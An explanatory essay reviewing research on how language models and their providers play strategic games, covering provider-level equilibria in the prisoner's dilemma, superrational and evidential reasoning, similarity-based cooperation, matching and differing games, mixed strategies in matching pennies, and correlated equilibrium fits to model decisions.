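*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models this idea as a game between providers. A very large number of clients, in randomly formed groups, simultaneously play an ordinary game that has several roles, such as buyer and seller. Each client follows the advice of one provider, and everyone knows each provider's share of the clients in each role. A provider knows its clients' roles but not who advises their opponents. It decides what to tell its clients in each role, and its payoff is its clients' total earnings.

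Suppose one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers. The first provider's clients never meet each other, so each client's earnings depend on its own choice and on sellers the provider doesn't advise. The clients' total earnings are therefore highest when each plays its own best reply. Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider serves only one role, the equilibria between providers produce the same overall play as the Nash equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, everyone still defects even if a single provider advises every buyer.

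### A large and a small provider in the dilemma

The result changes when a provider advises both sides. In Shaki and colleagues' example, mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each −4. A lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. These are the usual payoffs minus five points each, so the incentives are the same. One provider advises 90 percent of the clients in each role, and its rival advises the other 10 percent.

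If the small provider tells all its clients to defect, the large provider can expect these average payoffs, calculated from the rules of the example:

| Large provider's instruction | Against its own clients (90%) | Against the rival's clients (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles cooperate | −2 | −5 | −2.3 |
| One role cooperates, the other defects | −2.5 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Both roles defect | −4 | −4 | −4 |

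The large provider does best by having all its clients cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The small provider's clients mostly meet these cooperators, so the small provider does best by having its clients defect. Its clients then average −0.4 (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × −4), compared with −2 if they cooperated. This is the only equilibrium, and the large provider's clients average −2.3 in it. Shaki and colleagues show that a provider with a large enough share always does worse per client than its rival in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

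The market share a provider needs depends on the payoffs. Against rivals whose clients always defect, the clients of a provider with share p average −2p − 5(1 − p) if they all cooperate and −2.5p − 4.5(1 − p) if only those in one role do. The provider does best by telling all its clients to cooperate when p exceeds one half. If five providers each advised a fifth of the clients and four told theirs to defect, the remaining provider would do best to tell its clients to defect too, so this route to cooperation depends on a concentrated market.

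### When size helps

A large share can also be an advantage. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, three players each choose 0 or 1, and those who choose the majority option split a prize of 100. One provider again has a 90 percent share in every role and the other has 10 percent, and each tosses a coin to pick one number for all its clients.

If both providers pick the same number, every client gets 33.3. If they pick different numbers, the large provider's clients are usually in the majority and average 36, while the small provider's average 9.3. Across both cases, the large provider's clients average 34.7 and the small provider's average 21.3. The small provider does better by matching its rival and the large one by differing, as in matching pennies, so each does worse if the other can predict its number.

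The middle-sized provider can also do best. Shaki and colleagues describe a game in which ten players each pick a number, and a player wins a prize if exactly four players picked that number. Three providers advise five, four and one of the players. The middle provider's clients average 12.25, compared with just under 10 for the largest provider's, because five clients are one too many for a winning group. Without knowing the game, an analyst cannot say whether a provider's large share of users helps or hurts those users.

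### Repeated games and the attribution problem

If the providers meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other, so cooperation no longer requires a dominant provider. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem from game theory. They show that providers that care enough about the future can approximately sustain any combination of payoffs they can jointly achieve, as long as each provider gets more than the others could limit it to. The result is approximate in that a provider might still gain a small amount by deviating.

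The proof is difficult because providers see what clients did but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a planner, a burglar and a driver whom investigators question after a heist. Each blames one of the other two. If each is accused once, all three go free. If two blame the same person, that person is fined $2,100 and the accusers get $1,000 each. Three providers each advise 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent in each of the others. They agree that planners will blame burglars, burglars will blame drivers and drivers will blame planners. If 1 percent too many burglars then blame the planner, any of the three providers could be responsible.

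The proof solves this by reviewing one provider at a time:

- The provider under review normally follows the agreement, but at secret, random moments it makes a test move, telling all its clients in a role to take the same action.
- The others know its share, so they know the largest change it could cause alone. If another provider cheats during a test, the change exceeds this limit. That clears the provider under review, and the review moves to the next one.
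- If the provider under review departs from the agreement more often than the tests can explain, the others punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

A provider that cheats while another is under review can gain little before its own review. The theorem shows that cooperation is one of many possible outcomes, but it does not imply that real providers would adopt such an elaborate arrangement.

### What the model assumes

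Clients in the model always follow the advice they receive. Shaki and colleagues defend this assumption with research on people's reliance on AI, including a study in which participants agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. But people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it is wrong, whereas a client of the large provider in the dilemma could see that defecting would raise its average payoff from −2.3 to −0.4. The assumption is more plausible for software agents that act directly on a language model's output.

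Providers also have to care about their clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues observe that current models typically aim to give each user a useful response, and suggest that training on user feedback could lead future models to pursue something close to that total. This is uncertain because a user's rating mostly reflects how that user fared, so a client who cooperated and got −5 would have little reason to rate the advice highly.

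The analysis also assumes that each provider's share of users stays fixed. In the example, users would gain 1.9 points per game by moving from the large provider to the small one. If enough of them moved, the large provider would lose its reason to make everyone cooperate. Shaki and colleagues leave switching to future work.

They also say that their paper makes no empirical claim about current deployments. The closest existing case they mention is online advertising, where a bidding platform may represent several advertisers eligible for the same ad slot. The advertisers set budgets and goals, but the platform makes the individual bids.

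### Hofstadter's argument from likeness

Without a common decision maker, the case for cooperation has to rest on the players' similarity. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 magazine column in which Hofstadter argued that similarity is enough to justify cooperating. He had written to twenty friends and offered each a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with the usual payoffs in dollars. Each friend had to pick one action for all nineteen games. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

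His argument has five steps:

1. All the players are in the same situation, and they know it.
2. They choose by reasoning alone. Each relies on the others to do the same, and to rely on everyone else in turn.
3. A valid argument convinces every rational thinker. If reasoning settles the choice, all the players must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren far apart both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.
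4. Either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
5. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so the rational choice is to cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players who reason this way superrational. He also considers whether they should choose at random. Two players who both cooperate with probability p earn 1 + 3p − p² each on average, which is highest when p is 1, so randomising doesn't help them.

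Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to the argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. The friends evidently didn't meet the second condition, and Hofstadter himself accepts that players who regard their decisions as independent should defect.

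Two copies of a language model with the same prompt come closer to meeting the conditions than twenty friends do, but they may still give different answers if their reasoning depends on random draws.

### The causal objection

The most serious objection concerns the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. Even if all the players will choose alike, one player's cooperation doesn't cause the others to cooperate. Hofstadter imagines that the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. He says a player who switches from defecting to cooperating doesn't change those answers, but should change what they expect the answers to be. Critics reply that expecting better answers is no reason to switch if the answers stay the same.

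This is a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that an action can be evidence of something it doesn't cause.

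Lewis (1979) defends the causal side in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In his version of the dilemma, each of two players may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the thousand. He holds that taking the thousand is rational however alike the players are, because a player's choice doesn't affect whether that player gets the million. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the player's choice, and Lewis argues that another player who thinks alike can serve as the prediction.

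The two theories can disagree even when the players are only slightly alike. In Lewis's game, evidential reasoning favours declining the thousand once the average probability of a match exceeds 50.05 percent. The usual dilemma requires a higher probability. If the other player matches either action with probability m, cooperation earns 3m on average and defection earns 5(1 − m) + m, or 5 − 4m. Cooperation earns more when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

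An agreement rate above 71 percent is not enough for evidential reasoning to favour cooperation. Two models that are each known to cooperate independently with probability 0.9 agree 82 percent of the time, but one model's choice is no evidence about the other's. Each earns 2.7 points on average by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting, so evidential reasoning favours defection.

The case is different when a copy of the model doesn't know the shared disposition. Suppose that, like the analyst, it thinks the model's cooperation probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it treats its own choice as evidence about that disposition, it expects a payoff of 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting. A causal reasoner would still defect.

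### Players who can observe how alike they are

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid this dispute by analysing the people or companies that choose the agents' policies. Each submits a policy whose only input is a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ in the decision at hand. The policy can then cooperate with similar opponents and defect against others.

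In the main example, a cooperator gives the other player 3 points, while a defector gives itself 1 point. Each policy has a threshold and receives a difference score, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the score is no greater than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap between the thresholds becomes 0.1. This player then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80 percent of the time. The other player sees the gap too and cooperates 90 percent of the time. The first player gains 0.2 points by defecting more, but loses 0.3 because the other cooperates less. Lowering the threshold further only increases the loss, and raising it above 1 also makes the other player cooperate less. Mutual cooperation is therefore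 a Nash equilibrium, and a causal reasoner can accept it because changing one policy causes the other player to act differently.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, for example if both players set their thresholds to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues found that learning systems tend to end up there unless they are pretrained. They trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex dilemma, with each network repeatedly adjusting to the other. In 26 runs without pretraining, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to play its best reply to random opponents, and 26 of these pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5.

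### How language models react to similarity scores

Language models often cooperate when told that the other player is similar to them, even if the similarity has no connection to the game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent before a one-shot dilemma, with ten runs per score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

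Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, its cooperation rose steadily instead.
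- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. An AI judge found that the models regularly considered their own payoff but rarely the joint payoff. It also found that arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose.

Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with an equilibrium concept in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. With b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. With the usual payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects b + 5(1 − b). When b exceeds one half, this is less than the 3 from continuing to cooperate. The threshold is lower than 5/7 because a player who doesn't make the same change now keeps cooperating, rather than always doing the opposite. Kundu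 and colleagues concede that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as only a correlation would still defect.

The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated such scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

Kundu and colleagues also measured the actual similarity of five of the models and had them play using those scores. With scores from a moral or personality test, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72 percent of the optimal welfare. They defected almost every time when the scores came from a difficult knowledge exam, on which their answers differed much more. Since the models were the same, whether they cooperated depended largely on the choice of test.

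Training may also change how models respond to players similar to themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a shift in the opposite direction after reinforcement learning. In these dilemmas, two copies of a model have the same probability of cooperating but choose independently. Whatever one copy does, the other earns one more point by defecting, so training that rewards each copy's own score would favour defection.

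### Likeness between rival providers

Suppose several providers offer models that always cooperate in Shaki and colleagues' dilemma, and one of them advises 30 percent of the clients on each side. All clients average −2. If this provider tells its clients to defect, they meet cooperators 70 percent of the time, and their average rises to −1.2. The rival models continue to cooperate, even though they played the same way as the provider's own model before the change. So a provider deciding whether its clients should cooperate can count on changing both players' moves only in games between its own clients, however similar the other models are.

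Similarity between rival models still helps an outside analyst, who can use tests of one model to predict another. It can also lead to cooperation if both models treat it as evidence of what the other will do, but rival models differ in whether they treat it that way. At a similarity score of 100 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini always defected. If they played each other with that score, DeepSeek's user would get the worst payoff in the game.

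A benchmark score also does not reliably fall when a language model becomes less cooperative, as it must for cooperation to be an equilibrium in Oesterheld and colleagues' model. A provider could train its language model to defect in dilemmas without much effect on its answers to a personality test, and rivals would still see a high score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply a suitable measure, or that agents might be able to see that the same code produced both policies. Companies that keep their code private would probably need the mediator.

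## Games that reward matching and games that reward differing

In the prisoner's dilemma, similarity between models matters only if it changes what they do. In many other games it affects payoffs directly, because some games reward players for matching others' choices and some reward them for differing. Similarity therefore helps in some games and hurts in others.

### A hundred drivers and two roads

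Suppose 100 drivers choose between a northern and a southern road, and a trip takes one minute per car on the chosen road. If every driver flips a coin, about 50 take each road, with a standard deviation of 5, and the average trip takes 50.5 minutes. If all drivers ask copies of a model that always recommends the northern road, all 100 take it and every trip takes 100 minutes.

Now suppose the model recommends north to everyone on half of all days and south to everyone on the others. Each driver still takes each road half the time, as with the coin flips, but every trip takes 100 minutes.

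Other drivers can offset a shared recommendation if they know about it. If 40 drivers follow the model north and the other 60 flip coins, about 70 cars end up on the northern road and the average trip takes 58.3 minutes. If only 10 of the 60 go north, the roads are balanced. Once more than half of the drivers follow the model, the rest cannot balance the roads.

The effect reverses if the drivers want to meet for lunch but cannot call each other, and each road has one café. Coin flips would split the group between the two cafés, while the model that always answers "north" would send everyone to the same one.

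### What models do when matching or differing pays

Ballestero and colleagues studied both kinds of game with two players at a time. In their matching game, both players earn 1 if they give the same answer and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff equals the agreement rate. In the differing game, they earn 1 if their answers differ, so the average payoff is one minus the agreement rate. Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt earn 1 in the matching game and 0 in the differing game.

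Differing is easier than matching for players who can randomise. If a player picks each of n possible answers with equal probability, it matches any opponent with probability 1/n. This guarantees an average payoff of 1/n in a game that rewards matching and (n − 1)/n in one that rewards differing. With 100 possible answers, these payoffs are 0.01 and 0.99.

The experiment used twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city, a flower, a month or a positive number. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the other two treatments, the prompt promised a reward for giving the same answer as another player or for giving a different one. Sixteen models answered each request 50 times per treatment in November 2025, which makes 28,800 answers. The 301 human subjects, all in the United States, each took part in one treatment and could earn a bonus of $1. The table shows how often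 two players agreed, in percent:

| Players | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 3.5 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's when neither matching nor differing was rewarded (primary monoculture), and the models also adjusted their answers to the incentives (strategic monoculture). Copies of the same model did much better than people when matching was rewarded. They did much worse when differing was rewarded, succeeding 73 percent of the time compared with 96.5 percent for people.

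Pairing different models weakens both effects. When the game rewards differing, different models succeed 91 percent of the time, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between copies of the same model and people. When it rewards matching, their success rate is 19 percentage points below that of copies but still 22 points above that of people. Using several models would therefore help a firm a lot if it wants its agents to make different choices, but hurt it if it wants them to make the same choice.

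Different models can match because the same answers tend to stand out to them. When asked for any positive number, the models answered 1 only 5.8 percent of the time, but 78.8 percent of the time when they were rewarded for matching. When asked for a letter, "e" was only their fifth most common answer, but it made up half of their answers when they were rewarded for matching. Both are focal answers, like the even split in the ultimatum game. The models switched from their usual favourites to answers that another player was more likely to give.

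Agreement between copies rose for twelve of the sixteen models when the game rewarded matching, but fell for Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4. The incentives had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, whose copies agreed 92 or 93 percent of the time in all three treatments. Excluding Gemma lowers average agreement from 27 to 23 percent when the game rewards differing. Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted best, with 85 percent agreement when the game rewarded matching and 12 percent when it rewarded differing. Models with reasoning training were about as good at matching as the others, but better at differing.

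The models' prompts for matching and differing include the sentence "Think thoroughly before you answer", but the picking prompt doesn't, although Ballestero and colleagues write that the treatments differ only in their incentives. Some of the change from picking could come from that sentence. It cannot explain the gap between 72 and 27 percent, because the matching and differing prompts both contain it.

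One of the paper's more encouraging findings, that the best models appear to give about as many different answers as people when differing pays, may also rest on an error. The published averages for 50 people are 31.75 different answers in the picking treatment and 19.5 when differing pays, although people agreed much less often in the second case. With only 19.5 different answers, agreement could hardly be as low as 3.5 percent unless people were spread almost perfectly evenly across them. The two human figures may be swapped, in which case people gave far more varied answers than any of the models when differing pays.

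Pairs of models that agreed more in the picking treatment also tended to agree more in the other two. A developer can therefore get some idea of whether two agents will make the same choice by asking both a few ordinary questions.

### Why copies fail to differ

The models knew enough possible answers, and had no trouble writing long lists when Ballestero and colleagues asked each one to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies that both followed this procedure agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in the differing treatment. When only one copy followed it and the other answered the usual prompt, they agreed 4 percent of the time. Some of that improvement comes from the different instructions, which make the two copies less alike before either chooses.

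The models' written reasoning also shows that they usually understood the task. In the differing treatment, they mostly reasoned that they should choose an obscure answer. An AI judge found that the share of reasoning taking this approach was 68 percentage points higher than in the picking treatment, but agreement was only 31 points lower. This is probably because two copies of a model that look for an obscure city in the same way can choose the same one.

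A higher sampling temperature should help copies differ. In tests with ten of the models, agreement rose in all three treatments when each model ran at the lowest temperature it allowed. Agreement fell in all three at the highest temperature, but the differences were not statistically significant. A setting that helps copies differ therefore also makes it harder for them to match. Even at the extreme settings, the models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

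Telling the models who they were playing made little difference. The standard prompt described the other player as another language model. When the prompt described it as an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in games that reward matching and fell by 2 points in games that reward differing. When the prompt described the other player as a person, agreement rose by about 1 point in both kinds of game. None of these average effects was statistically significant, although models without reasoning training got significantly better at differing when told they faced a copy.

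This contrasts with the dilemmas of Kundu and colleagues, in which most models cooperated when told that the other player was very similar to them. A model that treats similarity as a reason to cooperate has an obvious action in those dilemmas, but in the differing game no single answer is right for both copies, so each has to randomise.

Giving the models personas didn't solve the problem either. Ballestero and colleagues assigned 14 models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of their human subjects. Copies of the same model then behaved somewhat more like people but were still clearly worse than people at differing. When different models played each other, the personas made matching harder without making differing any easier.

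### Choosing at random in matching pennies

Matching pennies combines the two kinds of game, since one player wants to match and the other to differ. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version with unequal prizes to test whether models can play a mixed strategy. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the row player's prize, and u is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000:

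| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k × u, u | u, 2u |
| **Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8. A larger k makes Top more attractive to the row player, but in equilibrium the row player still chooses Top half the time. This is because the row player's mixture has to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player's prizes don't depend on k. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, in units of u. These are equal when q = 1/k, so when k is 8 the column player should choose Left only 12.5 percent of the time.

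People don't play this way. The game comes from a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which 96 percent of row players chose Top when its prize was high.

Foster tested six models from five developers. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models, and the other three have openly available weights. The prompt described a single game against "another participant", labelled the actions with neutral letters and didn't mention randomising. It came in twelve versions that varied the letters and the order of the options. Each model answered each version 10 or 40 times per combination of prizes, in both roles. In a separate set of runs, the models could call a random number generator if they wanted to. With reasoning switched on and k at 8, they made these choices, in percent:

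| Player | Top | Top, with generator | Left | Left, with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 |

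Without the generator, all six models chose Top almost every time, much as people do. They differed more as column players. Gemini never chose Left, because it expected the row player to go for the large prize. In beauty-contest terms, its choices fit level-1 reasoning as the row player and level-2 as the column player. The models didn't play each other, but these rates imply that Gemini as column player would beat any of the six row players at least 95 percent of the time, compared with half the time in equilibrium.

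With k at 2 the game is symmetric, and every model chose Top in about half of its answers as row player. This happened because Top came first in half of the prompts and the models almost always chose the first option, so the even split doesn't show that they were mixing. Gemma chose the first option in all 1,440 of its answers, and the other five models did so at least 96 percent of the time. Given the same prompt, any two of these models would agree at least 93 percent of the time, while equilibrium play would give 50 percent. This is one of the clearest cases of models from different companies playing alike.

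The models often calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In a sample of written reasoning, Gemma and Qwen did this in every answer, and Haiku did it in every answer as column player. A player who chooses only once loses nothing by doing this if the opponent plays the equilibrium, because both actions then earn the same on average.

An opponent who learns a model's predictable choices can exploit them. To estimate how much the opponent gains, Foster used half of a model's answers to each prompt to find the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Without the generator, the opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. With it, the gain was 4 to 14 percent for four of the models and not statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna.

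In a second task, the model had no opponent and had to choose one letter with a given probability, such as two-thirds. With reasoning on and unequal probabilities, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the letter with the higher probability, and the other two models nearly always did. So even a model that has worked out the right mixture cannot be expected to play it unaided.

Showing the models their own earlier choices replaced one predictable pattern with another. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent for fair coin flips. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while only about 12 would if the choices were made by flipping a fair coin.

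The random number generator almost solved this second problem. The models used it in nearly every decision, and their average error fell from 15 to 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance would produce. In matching pennies, it helped only the models that called it. Gemma did so in 98 percent of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7 percent when k was higher, so at those higher values it kept choosing Top. A user who knows the right mixture is therefore better off putting it in the prompt and supplying the generator than leaving either to the model.

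### Correlated equilibrium

Players can sometimes do better by coordinating their random choices than by choosing independently. Suppose two drivers earn 1 point each if they take different roads and nothing if they take the same one. If each flips a coin to choose a road, they succeed half the time. Now suppose a third party flips one coin to decide which driver takes the north road and which takes the south, and tells each driver only their own road. A driver who hears "north" knows that the other has heard "south", so switching roads would lose the point. Both drivers therefore follow the advice and always earn 1 point.

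This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions in which each player, told only its own action, has no reason to choose a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

The same method works for 100 drivers. If a navigation company picks 50 of them at random and sends them north, a driver who follows the advice travels for 50 minutes, and one who switches travels for 51. Unlike a provider's advice to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, this advice is in each driver's own interest, so separate decision makers would follow it too.

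Copies of a model cannot produce this outcome if they all receive the same prompt and have no source of randomness, because they have no way to determine which part each should play. The provider has to give each copy something different, such as a role or a random number.

### Fitting a correlated equilibrium to 201,600 decisions

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a version of correlated equilibrium for players who make mistakes. Let P be the joint distribution of actions. For every action a that a player might be told to take, and every alternative b, they require that

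Σ P(a, others' actions) × [payoff from b − payoff from a] ≤ γ,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. The left side is the average gain from switching to b, weighted by how often the player is told to take a. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, γ is 0. Zhao and colleagues let it be positive, with a separate value for each player and action, so players may sometimes take an action that isn't their best.

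Many distributions can meet these limits. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to giving every combination of actions the same probability. This guarantees a single prediction for any values of γ.

It also means that the method sometimes predicts no correlation. In the game with two drivers, a driver who expects the other to take each road half the time gains nothing by switching, so giving each of the four combinations of roads a probability of one quarter meets the limits even when γ is 0. No distribution has higher entropy, so the method always predicts independent coin flips in this game. It therefore can't describe drivers who follow a shared coin, or two copies of a model that always take the same road.

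Zhao and colleagues compared their method with logit quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and independently of each other. They collected 201,600 decisions by six models in twelve games with two actions per player and combined them with published results from people. The table shows the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed distributions, which is zero for a perfect fit:

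| Players | Distributions | Correlated version | Logit version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 | −57% |
| Two models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 | −3.0% |
| A person and a model | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 | +12.5% |

The correlated version describes people's play much better than the logit version does, but for play between models the improvement is only 3 percent. There, it fits better in five of the twelve games and worse in seven, and without the game where its advantage is largest, the logit version would fit better on average.

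The comparison also favours the new method because it has more values to adjust. In a game with two actions per player, it has four values of γ, while the logit version has one parameter. Zhao and colleagues chose these values and measured the fit on the same data, and in that case having more adjustable values usually improves the fit. They acknowledge that their results describe observed play and don't test predictions of new play.

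All six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each) come from OpenAI, so the data contain no games between models from different companies. No person played against a model either. Zhao and colleagues constructed the 144 human-model distributions by multiplying people's choice frequencies by the models', which makes the choices independent by design.

The models' choices are unlikely to depend on one another, although the method's name suggests they do. Each decision came from a separate request with no history, no shared signal and no information about which model was on the other side. Some pairs were assembled afterwards from separately collected decisions. Any dependence would have to come from something both prompts had in common, such as the order of the options.

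A direct test of dependence would compare each observed joint distribution with the product of the two models' separate choice frequencies. If the choices are independent, the divergence between the two should average about 0.0025 with 200 pairs of decisions, roughly a hundredth of the correlated version's 0.235. The product of frequencies ignores the payoffs, so it isn't a theory of play, but it shows that a better fit than the logit version is little evidence of dependence.

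Zhao and colleagues found larger improvements in games with more actions or a third player. The new method had the lower average divergence in six of seven larger two-player games, and in a three-player game it fitted better for all 56 combinations of models. These comparisons use the same six models and again evaluate each method on the data it was fitted to. The new method did worse where play was nearly deterministic. In one three-action game, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini chose the same equilibrium 98 to 99 percent of the time, and the logit version fitted better because the entropy rule spreads probability over other outcomes. Foster also found near-deterministic play in most models without a random number generator, so the new method may be least accurate for the models whose choices are easiest to predict.
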